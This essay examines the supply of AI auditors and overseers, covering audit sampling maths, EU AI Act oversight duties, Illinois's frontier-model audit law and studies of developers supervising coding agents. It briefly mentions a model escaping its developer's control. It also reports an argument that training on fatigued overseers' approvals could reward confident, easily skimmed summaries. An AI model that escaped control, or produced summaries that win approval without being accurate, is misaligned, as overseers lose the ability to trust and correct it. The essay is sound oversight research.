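The formal route into technical auditing takes years. ISACA, a professional association, requires five years of relevant work for its main qualification in auditing information systems, although education can replace up to three of them. In 2025 it introduced an AI audit qualification for people who already hold an auditing or accounting qualification. Many information technology auditors start at accounting firms, so graduate hiring there affects how many people enter the field. Business Insider reported in 2025 that PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, planned to cut its entry-level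 hiring in the United States by about a third over three years, partly because of AI.

### What an audit is worth if the auditor misses errors

A domain auditor usually reads a sample of an AI system's decisions. If the AI gets a share *p* of cases wrong and the auditor recognises a share *s* of those errors, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is

(1 − *p* × *s*)^*n*

This chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3 ÷ (*p* × *s*). An auditor who recognises every error and finds none in 300 cases can therefore be fairly confident that the AI is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

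An auditor who recognises only half of the errors would need 600 cases to support the same conclusion. If that auditor finds no errors in 300 cases, they can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 2 percent. The table shows how many cases an auditor needs to support a claim about the error rate, and how many hours the work takes at ten minutes a case.

| Claim to support | Auditor recognises every error | Auditor recognises half of them |
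|---|---|---|
| Wrong less than 1% of the time | 300 cases, 50 hours | 600 cases, 100 hours |
| Wrong less than 0.1% of the time | 3,000 cases, 500 hours | 6,000 cases, 1,000 hours |

As AI becomes more accurate, experts need more time to confirm that accuracy from a random sample. Auditors can save time by focusing on the cases most likely to go wrong, but only if they know which cases those are.

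A loss of skill is also hard to see in an audit report, because an unskilled auditor finds fewer errors and the AI looks better. Reading more cases can make up for errors that the auditor sometimes overlooks, but not for a kind of error that the auditor never recognises. Before relying on a clean report, a regulator should find out how many planted errors the auditor can detect.

### Europe requires competent overseers

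The EU's AI Act creates demand mainly for people with the skills of domain auditors, although it calls their work oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, notice when they behave abnormally, and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also stop using a system and inform the developer and the authorities if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed.

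In 2026 the European Union postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. AI systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. Demand for competent overseers will therefore grow over several years as organisations replace older systems.

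The postponement gives employers more time to train people, but the law gives them little guidance on what to teach. Gan and Gan point out that neither article specifies how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify their competence for a period when an automated tool is unavailable. Article 26 also lets organisations decide how to arrange their own staff. Companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, according to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but a chart doesn't show whether the people responsible could find a mistake.

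Europe requires outside examination much less often. Some high-risk products need an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a government has approved to check products against EU rules. But the 2026 amendment clarifies that adding AI to a product does not automatically trigger this assessment, and manufacturers can still follow agreed technical standards instead where other product laws allow it. The amendment also lists the kinds of AI system that notified bodies can apply to assess. Among high-risk uses outside regulated products, the list includes only biometric ones, such as recognising faces or emotions.

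Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already examine products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them without approval under the AI Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This lets Europe start with its existing product examiners instead of waiting for a new profession. These examiners know the products well but may not know how to examine a neural network.

### Illinois requires independent audits

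The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) creates demand for technical auditors. From 2028, it requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. California and New York have similar safety laws, but Illinois is the only one of the three to require such an audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

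The auditor examines whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have enough power to carry it out.

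Much of this resembles ordinary compliance work, and an experienced financial auditor could do part of it. But the act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check such a statement, an auditor has to judge whether the developer's tests could have detected the danger, which takes knowledge of AI models. The act therefore requires audit firms to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

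The number of people needed is small. Suppose ten companies qualify and each annual audit takes twelve people three months. That work would fill 30 full-time jobs. If a tenth of those auditors left each year, the profession would need three new ones a year. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in 2025 that it alone had more than 100 technical staff.

Europe's requirement could involve far more people. If 20,000 organisations each used one high-risk system and assigned three people to oversee it half-time, they would need the equivalent of 30,000 full-time overseers. Both sets of numbers are invented, but even with a tenth as many overseers and ten times as many auditors, overseers would outnumber auditors ten to one.

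If governments required audits of every high-risk system, and each of those 20,000 systems needed one month of a technical auditor's time a year, the work would occupy about 1,700 people. Companies would be unlikely to find them all among the senior staff of AI laboratories, so the supply of mid-level testers, security analysts and information technology auditors would matter much more.

### What people who supervise AI say about it

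Software developers already spend much of their time supervising AI, so their experience gives some idea of what other overseers will face. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. One estimated that over 70 percent of their job was now reviewing and revising code instead of writing it.

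Some engineers worried that relying on Claude could erode the coding skills they need to supervise it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision." When people track down a fault themselves, they also read code and documentation unrelated to it, and so learn how the whole system works. They miss this when Claude goes straight to the problem. One engineer worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to write code. Others thought their skills would come back if they needed them, and some occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice.

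Senior staff also noticed that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions. One employee sent 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude. This may weaken training, because an experienced colleague can notice when a beginner is asking the wrong question. But one senior engineer who regretted the change also thought juniors were getting better answers and learning faster.

These are opinions from volunteers at a company that sells the product, and their answers were not anonymous. The models of August 2025 are far behind today's, so engineers can probably delegate much more now. In the six months before the survey, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input in a coding session rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and people gave it fewer instructions per session. If this has continued, engineers now have less contact with the details they are supposed to supervise.

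For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used AI agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. Most had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers set limits on what an agent could do, planned the task with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work, perhaps partly because they gave agents small, short tasks.

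The developers found the code difficult to review because they had not written it. One spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else.

Many therefore took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, accepted code that passed its tests, or skimmed the agent's summary. They also tended to trust agents more on subjects they knew little about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking it looked right. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although AI models often make the same mistakes.

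The shortcuts may be sensible for a prototype, but they would defeat the purpose of an audit. An auditor always examines something that other people or machines made, and has to question the plan, the tests and the summary as well as the product. The interviews also suggest that experience is not enough, since these developers had plenty and still checked superficially when short of time. A company could keep all its mid-level staff and still have poor oversight if it gives them too much to review.

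Developers now also delegate much of the reviewing to agents, more than any other part of supervision, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). Some look at the code themselves only after several rounds of AI review, because they think people and agents catch different errors. They also keep some supervision for themselves so that they continue to understand the work. This helps their own skills, but if agents do the routine reviewing, beginners lose another way to practise judging code.

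Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks almost as often as software engineers. Sessions also succeeded more often when the person knew more about the subject of the task. A domain auditor such as an accountant might therefore be able to build tools for testing an AI system that prepares accounts, without first becoming a programmer. However, Anthropic judged success by evidence such as code passing its tests, which does not show that the user could have found a hidden error.

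### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a stronger version of the engineers' worry, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent repeatedly asks for approval, and most of its requests are harmless. The overseer stops reading them carefully and, like the operators Bainbridge described, is poorly prepared for the rare request that matters.

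They also note that developers often train models on users' reactions, so if tired overseers approve whatever looks convincing, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next model would then be harder to oversee, even though nobody intended it.

The argument is plausible, but the claim that overseeing AI damages people's abilities goes further than the evidence. Some of the support comes from developers' own accounts and from a study of brain activity during essay writing. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors, although it could have missed a moderate one. Nobody has shown the training loop working in a real product.

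Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that people must follow as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and records would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but warn that people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a system more because it offers an explanation, even a wrong one.

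The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would be useful to auditors whether or not oversight damages skill. An auditor could plant errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them, and could also check whether overseers spend longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. If overseers disagree with the AI less often over time, the AI may have improved or the overseers may have stopped thinking, and planted errors would help auditors tell which. The results of these checks would be much better evidence of competence under Article 26 than an organisational chart. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could misuse such data to monitor staff, and that people may learn to do well on the checks without overseeing any better.

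They also recommend that the person who approves an AI system's work not benefit from approving it. A developer who wants to finish a task has a reason to accept the agent's code that an independent auditor lacks. An auditor who examines a system for a few weeks a year also avoids the fatigue of approving its actions every day. This is a good reason to have auditors as well as overseers, but auditors cannot stop bad decisions made between audits.

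### Independence, access and pay

If the world needs only dozens of technical auditors for frontier models, audit firms can recruit them from the senior staff of AI companies, universities and government institutes. The loss of mid-level jobs would then hardly affect the supply of auditors for many years, because a fall in the number of beginners takes that long to reduce the number of senior people. Other obstacles to auditing AI systems look more immediate.

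Independent auditors are hard to find because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, and may still own shares in them. The Illinois act bars a developer from hiring an audit firm if either has a financial interest in the other, and the firm must report any conflicts of interest among its staff. The act does not define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether a firm that sells a developer other services could also audit it.

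The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It is not allowed to make the payment depend on the result, but nothing in the audit requirement stops it from hiring a more lenient firm the following year. Financial auditors have the same problem, and governments responded by creating regulators to inspect their work. A similar regulator for AI audits would need technical experts of its own.

Access may matter even more than the number of auditors, because even a skilled auditor who sees only the developer's own summaries can do little more than check that they are consistent. The Illinois act entitles auditors to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. But the developer can restrict copying and note-taking, and can require auditors to read the material at its offices. These restrictions reduce the risk of a leak, which could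 expose trade secrets or help someone attack the company, but they also slow audits. A developer and its auditor could also disagree about what is reasonably necessary.

Large developers can easily afford to pay auditors well. If twelve auditors each earned $1 million a year, three months of their time would cost $3 million, or 0.6 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the act covers. Public bodies find it harder to compete with AI companies for staff because they usually have fixed pay scales and cannot offer shares. EU lawmakers wrote in the 2026 amendment that the European Commission should give its AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but they left the number to the EU's budget.

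Recruitment of senior people can also fall behind when the amount of work grows quickly. Gan and Gan compared two groups that evaluate papers for the AI conference ICLR. Reviewers assess individual papers, while area chairs weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8 percent. The number of reviewers more than doubled after the conference began requiring authors to provide them. That rule did not cover area chairs, whose number rose by only 31.9 percent, so each handled about 14 papers instead of 12.

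An audit firm could face the same difficulty. It might quickly hire people to run tests and read documents, but the act also requires a lead auditor to sign the report and certify its results. That person must decide what to conclude when test results conflict, and probably needs years of experience in both AI and auditing. Firms can find enough such people if audits remain rare, but if audits become common, the obvious people to train are today's mid-level engineers and auditors.

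Domain auditors are harder to recruit this way. A hospital cannot replace its radiologists with a few senior engineers, and a senior radiologist who audits AI all day is not treating patients. The number of domain auditors needed also grows with the number of organisations that use AI, while the number of frontier audits grows only with the number of large developers.

The Illinois audits should eventually provide better information about the technical side. Each report must list the people who took part and describe their methods, and developers must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. If developers leave the names in, researchers could see, starting in 2028, how many auditors there are, where they used to work, and whether the same few people sign every report.
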